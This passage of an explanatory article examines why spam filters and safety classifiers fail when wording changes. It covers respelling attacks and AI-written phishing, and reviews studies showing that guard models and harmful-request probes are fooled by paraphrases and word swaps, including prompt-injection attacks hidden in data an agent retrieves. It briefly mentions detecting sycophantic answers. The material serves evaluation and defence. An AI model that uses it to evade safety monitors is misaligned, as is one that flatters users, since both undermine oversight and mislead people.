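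Jorgensen and colleagues noticed the same kind of problem in a compression filter that used only the first 2,500 bytes of each message. Their attack added innocent words to the end of spam messages, where this limit could exclude them. When they raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, the filter's recall under the attack fell to 63%.

The 100% figure and the low figures for text at the end are therefore both weak evidence of how easily spammers can fool neural filters that process whole messages. Both networks are also small and old by current standards. The study does show that a filter is easy to fool if it judges a message by its opening.

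Attacks that change spelling provide better evidence that neural classifiers remain vulnerable. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran three published attacks on a small version of BERT that sorted news articles by topic. These attacks change characters in an article to try to make the network misclassify it. With a standard tokenizer, SentencePiece, the attacks succeeded on 71.3% of the articles that the network had classified correctly. The task was not spam filtering, but the network did receive the altered text.

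### RETVec and respelled words

RETVec, which Bursztein and colleagues developed at Google, replaces the tokenizer with a method that gives similar numbers to words with similar spelling. It works in two steps:

1. Every character has a standard number in Unicode, the system computers use to represent text. RETVec writes that number as 24 binary digits, so a word of up to 16 characters becomes a list of 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones. No word is outside its vocabulary, because it doesn't have one.
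2. A small network with about 230,000 parameters turns this list into an embedding of 256 numbers. Its training data consisted of words from 157 languages, each in several altered versions with letters inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped. Training moved versions of the same word closer together and different words further apart.

The alterations changed at most a quarter of a word's characters. T3's "cla1m", "fr3e" and "pr1ze" are within that limit, so their embeddings should be close to those of "claim", "free" and "prize". A spam filter that has learned the normal spellings could then recognise the altered ones.

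Replacing SentencePiece with RETVec cut the success rate of attacks on the news classifier from 71.3% to 44.8%. Almost all of this improvement came from the first step, since the binary digits alone cut the rate to 45.6%. The second step helped more against random typos. RETVec makes respelling less effective, but an attack that works nearly half the time is still a serious threat if the attacker can keep trying.

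Google (2023) says that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%. Bursztein and colleagues explain that this figure is the share of previously missed spam that the new filter caught. Recall rose by about 0.51 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.80%. Together these figures imply that the old filter missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. Google also reports a 19.4% lower false positive rate, presumably from a separate comparison, because Bursztein and colleagues held that rate fixed.

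The tests used Google's own mail, and Google did not report how much of the extra spam contained respelled words. Google lists lookalike characters, invisible characters and added keywords as common tricks. RETVec is designed to handle the first two, but nothing in its design stops innocent keywords from offsetting suspicious ones. It also does not place "complimentary" near "free", because it compares only spelling, and the rest of the network has to learn what words mean.

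### How much spam do language models write?

Respelled words are easy to spot, but spammers can also use a language model to write many fluent versions of the same message. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a study by academic researchers and Barracuda, gives the most careful estimate of how common this is. By April 2025, AI had generated about 51% of the spam in Barracuda's data. The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which someone impersonates a colleague or supplier, usually to get a payment.

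Nobody knows for certain whether AI wrote each email, so the researchers relied on detectors of AI-generated text. Shen and colleagues found that such detectors can wrongly flag much human writing from unfamiliar sources. Hao and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their detectors on malicious emails sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, almost all of which people must have written. The check would be less reliable if human spammers have since changed their style. The estimate is also more than a year and a half old, and the share of AI-generated emails was rising steadily, so that share is probably higher now.

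ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* cites higher figures from the security company Kaseya, which says that 83% of phishing emails use AI content "in some way" and that 40% of business email compromise uses it. The 83% figure has a broader definition and covers a different kind of email, and the article doesn't explain how either figure was measured.

Hao says in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and reduce grammatical errors and typos. The researchers inferred this from the emails, some of which look like reworded versions of one another. According to Barracuda, AI-generated emails were more formal and had fewer errors than human-written ones but conveyed about as much urgency. This suggests that most attackers were changing the wording and keeping the tactics. Afane and colleagues' test,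 in which GPT-4o was told to avoid urgent language, was therefore probably harder for filters than the typical AI-written spam of early 2025.

Language models let spammers reword a message with very little effort, but other changes still take more. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports 2025 data from Cofense, a company that analyses phishing. Of the web addresses that began an attack, 76% appeared only once among Cofense's customers, so a list of known bad addresses would have missed them. But 94% of those one-off addresses used infrastructure that Cofense had seen before. A filter that checks the infrastructure behind a link can therefore recognise many attacks whose text and address are both new. It would not help with the 18% of malicious emails that were purely conversational, which try to persuade the recipient to reply or carry out a routine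 task.

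## What decides whether a learned feature survives a change of wording?

A feature survives a change of wording only if the reworded message still contains it and the classifier gives it enough weight to decide the label. Even when the feature is present, the classifier may give it too little weight. For example, a filter may have learned to recognise a request for a password under a false identity but give more weight to a stock phrase, because the phrase predicted the label better in the training data.

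### A core feature against a surface cue

A core feature is tied to what makes the label correct, like the request for a password. A surface cue is a feature of wording, spelling or format that occurs with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere, like a greeting that one spammer's software puts in every message.

Suppose a spam filter uses one core feature and one surface cue, each of which points to either spam or legitimate mail, and half of all mail is spam. The core feature is right 90% of the time in both training and use. The surface cue is right 98% of the time in training but only 50% in use, when it carries no information. Given the label, their errors are independent.

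The most accurate way to combine them on the training data is to give each a weight equal to the natural logarithm of its odds of being right:

core feature: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

surface cue: ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89

The filter adds a feature's weight if it points to spam and subtracts it otherwise. The cue has the larger weight, so it decides the label whenever it disagrees with the core feature, and the core feature never changes a label. The filter is therefore as accurate as the cue, 98% in training and 50% in use. The core feature alone would have been 90% accurate in both.

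If we now add as many training examples from a second source, where the cue is right only 50% of the time, the cue's overall accuracy drops to 74% and its weight to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. The classifier then follows the core feature whenever the two conflict. Its accuracy in use rises from 50% to 90%, but its accuracy on mail from the first source falls from 98% to 90%. A much smaller second source would have the same effect, provided it supplies more than a sixth of the examples, because the cue's overall accuracy is then below 90%.

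The arithmetic implies that whether a learned feature survives a change of wording depends on how well the cue predicts the label in training and how varied the training sources are. A neural network also has to find its features in the text, so survival also depends on how easily it can extract each one and which ones pretraining has already supplied.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule like "follow the cue" a shortcut. A shortcut does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on out-of-distribution data. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but already fails on new examples from the same source, so a random test split exposes overfitting but not a shortcut.

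They demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network labelled new pictures correctly when the positions followed the same pattern, but did no better than guessing when they changed. It had learned to classify the pictures by position rather than shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

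Language datasets contain shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a dataset of arguments on which BERT seemed to reason well. The word "not" alone was enough to pick the right line of argument more often than chance, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed such cues.

Part of the explanation is that ordinary training only requires a network to separate the classes, so the network can use any feature that does this. A generative classifier must model what the inputs of each class look like, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that this protects it from relying on shortcuts. But naive Bayes is also generative, and adding words to an input can easily make it misclassify, so a crude model of the inputs is not enough.

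Researchers still have no single formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. Some define it as a feature that fails under distribution shift, others as any feature whose correlation with the label is not causal. The causal definition is hard to apply to spam, because the sender's purpose arguably causes both the request for a password and the words around it.

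### How well the cue predicts

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) varied the strength of a cue in Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the cue. In different versions of the training data, the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images.

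Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handled worst. It was 91.9% when the background matched the bird in half of the training images, 73.8% when it matched in 95% of them, and 38.4% when it matched in all of them. A network that saw no counterexamples in training therefore did worse than random guessing on some of the birds in front of the wrong background.

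### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many fragile features are truly predictive, rather than accidents of a small training set that more data would remove. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network mislabel them.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for input x. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. They call it robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker changes every input in the most harmful way allowed. If the surface cue in the worked case takes the values +1 and −1, this average is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 in training, so the cue is very useful. If a spammer can reverse the cue in every message he sends, the average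 over spam becomes −1. He cannot remove the request for a password without giving up the scheme.

Their main experiment used the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, for example "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly, so that a trained network labels the picture "cat". To a person it is still plainly a dog.
3. Put the picture in a new training set with the label "cat".
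4. Train a new network only on such pictures, and test it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

With target classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, so all dogs were labeled as cats. A network that relied on what people see would have been wrong on every dog, but this one still classified 43.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly. It must have learned patterns that people do not notice and that also predict the label in ordinary photographs.

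The experiment has held up well. The online journal *Distill* published replies from several research groups, and according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics replicated and extended the findings. Two of the replies narrow the conclusion. Gabriel Goh showed that a little information about visible features leaks into the version with random labels, which accounts for a small part of its accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not use predictive features, so some adversarial examples may simply be errors of the network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that predictive but fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples.

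Later work disputes how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a feature should count as useful only if it helps under several ways of training a network. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to interference between features, which occurs because networks pack many features into fewer internal numbers.

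However that dispute ends, a spammer can type any word that a spam filter associates with legitimate mail, even if the association is real. A name such as "enrononline" does indicate legitimate mail at Enron, and another million Enron emails would only confirm it.

### How easily a network can extract a feature

The weights in the worked case depend only on how often each feature is right, which is called its predictivity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) showed that which features a network uses also depends on their availability, or how easily the network can extract them from the input.

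One experiment used artificial data in which each input was a list of 100 numbers that mixed two features, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was made more available by multiplying its contribution by a larger factor. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With an amplification of 64, they relied on a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time more than the best possible classifier for the same data would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models.

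Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a very wide two-layer network of ReLU units, using several approximations. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart the two classes are on that feature. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The weaker feature therefore wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The formula gives the direction of the bias and says little about its size. In a linear network, amplification makes no difference.

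On photographs from a version of Waterbirds, networks also followed the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. Hermann and colleagues did not test text, but it seems plausible that a fixed phrase with its own tokens is more available than a password request spread over three sentences.

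Filters that add up a weight for each word or short phrase are linear, so they should have little of this bias among those features. But they have no other features, and no single phrase amounts to a false identity.

### Simplicity bias

Simple features are one kind of available feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to use it. In one dataset, the simple feature was a number whose sign gave the right label 95% of the time. Each complex feature was a number whose range was divided into seven bands that alternated between the two classes. A classifier needs six straight pieces to use a complex feature, but it then labels every input correctly.

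The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the perfect features. When the researchers removed the simple feature before training, the same kinds of network learned the bands and reached 100%, which shows they were capable of learning the better rule. Neither combining several networks nor training on adversarial examples helped.

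The researchers designed these cases to be extreme, and it is hard to say how simple a feature of an email is. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) remarks that availability is much harder to define than predictivity. Some researchers call a feature simple if it varies slowly with the input, others if a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network, and others if a short program can compute it. Availability and predictivity are also hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the label.

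*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, reviews evidence that neural networks learn simple statistics first, as language models do with short n-grams. It also raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns come early only because they tend to be frequent in the training data. The difference matters for spam, because a stock phrase from a mass mailing is frequent even if it isn't simple.

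### More data from the same source

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) explains the bias with the minimum description length principle, which one of the compression filters is also based on. Under this principle, a learner chooses the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and to encode the labels it does not predict with certainty.

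In an invented example, a simple rule takes 50 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a complex rule takes 500 bits and is right 98% of the time. Encoding each label then takes an average of 0.47 bits with the simple rule and 0.14 bits with the complex one.

| Training examples | Total for the simple rule | Total for the complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 519 bits | 641 bits |
| 2,000 | 988 bits | 783 bits |

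The learner switches to the complex rule at about 1,370 examples. More data makes the classifier more robust if the simple rule is a shortcut and the complex one is the core feature. It makes the classifier worse in use if the simple rule is the core feature and the complex one is an unreliable cue, as it could be in the worked case. Kasetty and colleagues predicted both effects and found that networks used features in the predicted order on a partly artificial benchmark.

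Geirhos and colleagues say that adding more data alone rarely removes shortcuts. Kasetty and colleagues agree for some cases, but also explain why it sometimes does.

### How varied the sources are

Data from another source is more useful because it can contain counterexamples to the cue. This may be why a broader range of legitimate email reduced false positives in the CyberCane tests.

Variety in the training data can also create a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because the rate differed between hospitals. If two hospitals each supply half of the scans, and pneumonia appears in 80% of one's scans and 10% of the other's, a network can be right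 85% of the time by predicting pneumonia for every scan from the first hospital and none from the second.

In many spam datasets, all the spam comes from one collection and all the legitimate mail from another, as in the main CyberCane test. This is the worst form of the problem, because anything that identifies the collection, such as its period or usual topics, predicts the label perfectly. Adding sources helps only if they break the link between source and label, which is simplest when each source contains both spam and legitimate mail.

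No finite number of training sources guarantees that a classifier will do well on a new source. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee this, but only as the number of sources and the number of examples both tend to infinity.

### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining can make a core feature available before the network is trained on any labelled emails, as with "complimentary gift" in the miniature network. This probably explains much of why pretrained transformers lost less accuracy under distribution shift than older models in the tests by Hendrycks and others.

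A model may not use a feature it has learned. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, asked large language models to sort texts by genre, such as news or reviews, with topic as the surface cue. One prompt contained five labelled examples on the same topic as the test texts, and a second contained five on other topics. A third also used examples on other topics, but told the model to ignore the topic and attend to features such as tone, purpose and sentence structure.

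| | Same topic | Other topics | Other topics, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 82.0% |

GPT-4o's score fell by more than 20 points when the topic changed, and instructions alone recovered a third of the loss. In a second task, detecting machine-written text, instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.2% to 85.2%, above the 82.8% it had reached with examples on the same topic. The models could evidently already recognise style. Some of the gain may have come from clarifying the task, since the basic prompt never mentioned genre and the models had to guess what distinguished the examples. Each figure is based on only 250 texts, and the three models in the table date from 2024.

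Pretraining can also supply surface cues. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that accidental associations in training text lead language models to make confident, consistent errors, and that larger models make them too. A filter built on such a model could inherit a link between a country's name and fraud, for example, even if none of its labelled emails contained that link.

### Learning a feature and using it

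The results on instructions suggest that a classifier can fail on reworded input even when it has learned the right feature. The clearest evidence comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who tested the networks they had trained on Waterbirds on pictures with a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was about 94% for all of them, including the one that had scored only 38.4% with backgrounds present. That network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained without misleading backgrounds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

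To remedy this, Kirichenko and colleagues left every layer of the network except the last unchanged and trained a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the cue did not predict the label. In the worked case, the cue is right 50% of the time in such a set, so its new weight is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, while the core feature's weight stays at 2.20.

They tested this on two image datasets and two text datasets, with BERT as the network for text:

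| Task | Surface cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | mention of a group, such as Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

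Average accuracy fell in every row, as expected from the worked case, because the cue had been helping on typical examples. The gains were smaller for text. On the sentence task, training the whole network to do well on its worst group reached 77.7%, so reweighting did not recover all the accuracy that was possible.

The method cannot use a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images like those of Shah and colleagues, which show a handwritten digit above a car or truck. A new last layer could classify the vehicles accurately when the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in all of them. A few counterexamples can therefore be enough for a network to learn a core feature, even if they are far too few to make the network rely on it.

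The last layer may not be the best place to look. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that earlier layers are often far more useful than the last layer on new distributions. Classifiers built on them without any data from the new distribution often did about as well as a last layer retrained on that data. One suggested reason is that, by the last layer, training has squeezed all examples of a class close together and lost distinctions that matter elsewhere. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rescales a network's internal numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally before training a linear classifier on them. This would remove the kind of differences in amplification that Hermann and colleagues studied.

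When new wording defeats a filter, a few hundred well-chosen examples may repair it if the network has learned the core feature. Choosing them requires knowing which cue is at fault. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) identifies no existing general cure for simplicity bias itself, but proposes one.

### A limit on the error in use

Learning theory offers a more general answer to when a classifier will work on a new source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that has learned from one group of users and must now serve a new one. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the one in use the target, T. For any classifier h from a given class of classifiers, they proved that

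error on T ≤ error on S + ½d + λ

Here d, the divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ for classifiers of this class. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of inputs from S and some fraction from T, and ½d is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, on S plus on T, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both, so training on S alone can't be expected to produce one that does well on T.

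Suppose the class contains only the two rules from the worked case, "follow the core feature" and "follow the cue". The rules disagree on 11.6% of messages in training and 50% in use, so ½d is the difference, 0.384. The core feature has an error of 0.10 on each distribution, which sums to 0.20, and the cue has errors of 0.02 in training and 0.50 in use, which sum to 0.52. λ is the smaller sum, 0.20.

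| | Error on S | ½d | λ | Bound | True error on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 0.02 | 0.384 | 0.20 | 0.604 | 0.50 |
| Follow the core feature | 0.10 | 0.384 | 0.20 | 0.684 | 0.10 |

The bound holds for both rules, but it is lower for the cue, even though the cue performs much worse in use. Since d and λ are the same for every classifier in the class, the bound can rank classifiers only by their error on the source. We can use it to tell when transfer is possible, but not which of two classifiers that do well on the source will transfer.

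The bound also includes λ, which a developer usually cannot measure because it depends on the correct labels in the target. Unlabelled messages are enough to estimate d. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small where people broadly agree on what is spam. That is reasonable for two users in the same office, but less so when one of them wants a newsletter and the other does not.

Estimating d from a sample adds another term to the bound, which grows with the complexity of the class. For a linear filter that uses about 1,000 words, with 100,000 unlabelled messages from each distribution and 95% confidence, this term is about 2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit the number of mistakes the filter could make. Large networks are far more complex than this filter, so the term would be even larger for them with the same amount of data.

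Researchers use the bound mainly to design methods. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) still bases its training procedure on minimising an upper bound on the target error, though with a different measure of divergence. This requires a sample of the target data, but a spammer can change his messages after the developer has collected that sample.

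## How can one test whether a classifier responds to meaning or to wording?

Accuracy on a random test split can't show whether a filter responds to the meaning of messages or to their wording, because the two are usually correlated in such a split. To separate them, a developer can reword messages without changing their meaning, change their meaning while keeping nearly all the wording, compare the filter with an n-gram model, or test it on messages from a source that supplied none of the training data. Most of the recent evidence comes from classifiers that detect harmful requests to language models, but the tests work the same way for spam filters.

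### Rewording without changing the meaning

In a paraphrase test, a developer rewords messages without changing their meaning and counts how often the classifier's label changes. In the small corpus, naive Bayes fails this test because it labels S1 ("claim your free prize now") as spam but labels T4, which makes a similar offer in other words, as legitimate.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used paraphrases to test six guard models, which check whether a chatbot's answers are safe. One model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but scored "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41 and so labelled it unsafe. At least one paraphrase changed the label for 36% to 75% of the answers that a model had rated clearly unsafe, depending on the model, but for fewer than 1% of those it had rated clearly safe.

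These rates depend on how many paraphrases each answer has. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, at least one in a set of ten would change it 40% of the time. Some label changes may also be correct, because a paraphrase can alter the meaning by accident. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small language model to write the paraphrases and to check which ones had kept the original meaning.

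A classifier can pass a paraphrase test without responding to meaning. A filter that delivers every message would pass, because its label never changes. Pinneri and Louizos saw a milder form of this when they fine-tuned the guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. When the target was the average of the paraphrases' scores, labels changed much less often, but the scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy on a separate test fell slightly.

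A more cautious target avoided this. It reduced the average rate of label changes for one model, Llama Guard 3, from 45% to 25% and raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%. For styles missing from the fine-tuning data, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, the rate of label changes fell from 58% to 37% among clearly unsafe answers but rose from 6% to 10% among clearly safe ones.

### Changing the meaning and keeping the wording

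A minimal pair is two texts that share nearly all their wording but have different correct labels. "Do not reply, call the bank" is sensible advice, while "do not call the bank, reply" is something a phisher might write. Both contain the same six words, so a model that counts single words gives them the same score and labels exactly one correctly.

Most minimal pairs replace a word, which makes them easier to label than pairs that don't. If the harmful text contains "bomb" and the harmless one contains "bread", a list of forbidden words is enough to label both. So if any single word predicts the label across the whole set of pairs, passing the test is not good evidence that a classifier responds to meaning.

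Results also depend on whether researchers score texts individually or in pairs. If each pair has one harmful and one harmless text, a filter that flags everything labels half of the texts correctly but none of the pairs. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, applied this idea to the answers of 20 chat models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. If a model answers 90% of each version safely, the share of sets in which all three answers are safe can range from 70% to 90%. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers about equally often on average, but GPT-5.4 was more consistent within sets. The models' behaviour on the ambiguous requests was also unstable when only the wording changed. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers,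 including its own.

The people who write minimal pairs can also get the labels wrong. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) notes that native speakers often disagree about which sentence of a grammatical pair is acceptable. It also reports that using language models to check the labels makes the test easier for language models. Uppaal and colleagues used models for most of their checks, but four people then reviewed the requests and accepted the intended label at least 97.8% of the time.

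### Comparing with an n-gram model

An n-gram baseline is an n-gram model that a researcher trains and tests on the same examples as a neural network. If the baseline does as well as the network, the test gives no evidence that the network uses anything beyond short fragments of text.

Researchers often use baselines to check probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a language model as it processes a text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both an n-gram model and a rule that always picks the most common label.

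How much better a probe does than an n-gram model depends on the task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), probes distinguished positive from negative opinions with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for an n-gram model, which has trouble with sarcasm and phrases such as "not bad". *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a smaller gap in detecting answers that flatter users or give in to their opinions. The n-gram model's AUROC was within 0.03 of the probe's for Gemma 3 12B and within 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B.

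The network and the n-gram model may use different evidence even if their scores are equal. The rules about "free" and "now", for instance, fit the small corpus equally well. Comparing scores is least informative when both are close to 100%, because a better classifier could then score only slightly higher.

### Holding out whole sources

A developer can also train on every source but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each source. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 collections of prompts, which contained harmful requests or attacks on language models, ordinary prompts, or both. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections, but 0.912 when the test collection was left out of training. A separate probe could identify a prompt's collection 89% of the time. Eleven of the collections contained only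 one class, so knowing a prompt's collection often revealed its label.

A drop like this doesn't prove that the classifier relied on wording. The new source may cover different topics or be labeled by different standards of harm, or the classifier may need only a new threshold. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed useful only because of particular collections, the AUROC hardly changed, so those features probably don't explain the drop on their own.

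A good score on the held-out source is not conclusive either. Several collections may share a surface cue because their makers used similar methods, and a classifier that relies on this cue would do well on all of them.

### Probes for harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used all four kinds of test on probes that detect harmful requests. They trained each probe on one collection of harmless requests and one of harmful ones, using the numbers that a language model's last layer produced for the last token of each request.

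The table gives accuracy for probes on two of the seven models. The probes in the first four rows were trained on ordinary instructions from a collection called Alpaca and harmful requests from BeaverTailsEval. For the last two rows, the harmful requests came from AdvBench instead.

| Test requests | Correct label | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests from the training collections | both | 99.5% | 99.6% |
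| Dolly, unseen | harmless | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| HarmBench, unseen | harmful | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| AdvBench, unseen | harmful | 41.7% | 43.4% |
| AdvBench, made harmless | harmless | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| AdvBench, made harmless and paraphrased | harmless | 96.0% | 99.8% |

The probes were almost perfect in-distribution, but none caught more than 43.4% of the harmful requests in either HarmBench or AdvBench, across all seven models and two choices of harmful training data. When the harmful training requests came from ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Gemma 3 27B caught none of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

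Wang and colleagues changed the meaning of harmful requests but kept their form by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 79% of these harmless requests as harmful for Llama and 74% for Qwen. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless requests, the probes labelled nearly all of them correctly. The requests were harmless both times, so the change in wording must have changed the probes' labels.

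The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes as an n-gram baseline on the same pairs of collections. Its in-distribution accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. They concluded that probes learn trigger words and typical ways of phrasing instructions rather than harmfulness.

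### Were the internal states at fault, or the training data?

The experiments show convincingly that these probes relied heavily on wording. They don't rule out a usable feature for harmfulness in the models' internal states, because wording and harmfulness were correlated in the training data. Each class came from a different collection, as in many spam datasets, so nothing in the data favoured learning harmfulness over a shortcut.

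The results from different layers support this explanation. A probe on Llama's first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words, was already 97.9% accurate in-distribution, so the training collections were evidently easy to tell apart without much understanding of the requests. The same probe caught only 23.3% of AdvBench, while the probe on the last layer caught 41.7%.

Wang and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a small neural network as probes. Both failed in much the same way, so the team called superficial pattern-learning "inherent to the probing paradigm". These results rule out a fault in one type of classifier, but all the probes learned from the same kind of data, so the data could still be the cause.

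The n-gram comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because Wang and colleagues compared naive Bayes with the probes only on in-distribution data. Naive Bayes might have done better or worse than the probes on unseen collections. The original test was also so easy that even a probe that detected harmfulness well could have beaten naive Bayes by only a few points.

The harmless versions of the requests are also flawed. GPT-4o was instructed to choose words that looked or sounded like the originals, with "lauder clothes" given as an example replacement for "launder money". Paraphrasing changed the form of the instruction and probably also made such phrases more natural. Either change could have helped the probes.

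Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence that the models could recognise harmfulness. When asked whether requests were harmful, Llama 3.1 8B classified 99.8% of AdvBench and 99.5% of HarmBench correctly, and Qwen2.5 14B classified 99.4% and 96.5% correctly. They took this as proof that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. However, the reported results cover only ordinary harmless and harmful requests, not the altered ones, so the models' answers may also have depended partly on wording.

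### Probes trained on more varied data

If the training data caused the failure, more varied data should help. Fomin's probes for Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough comparison, because they used the same model and layer and were tested on three of the same unseen collections. The table shows the share of requests each probe labelled correctly.

| Training data | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
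|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 15.2% | 7.5% | 94.2% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 41.7% | 29.0% | 86.0% |
| All of Fomin's other collections | 90.8% | 42.8% | 99.6% |

Fomin's probe did better on all three collections, although it still missed more than half of HarmBench. The two studies prepared the prompts differently, so the training data may not explain the whole improvement. The choice of token also affects the result. When Fomin took the numbers from the token just before the model's answer, the probe caught about 65% of HarmBench.

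Varied data did not make the probes dependable. One collection, held out of training, contained attacks hidden in the data that an AI agent retrieves. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of these attacks, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) also found large differences between models. It combined separate probes for many kinds of harm, which worked well on HarmBench with the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B but much less well with Qwen2 7B.

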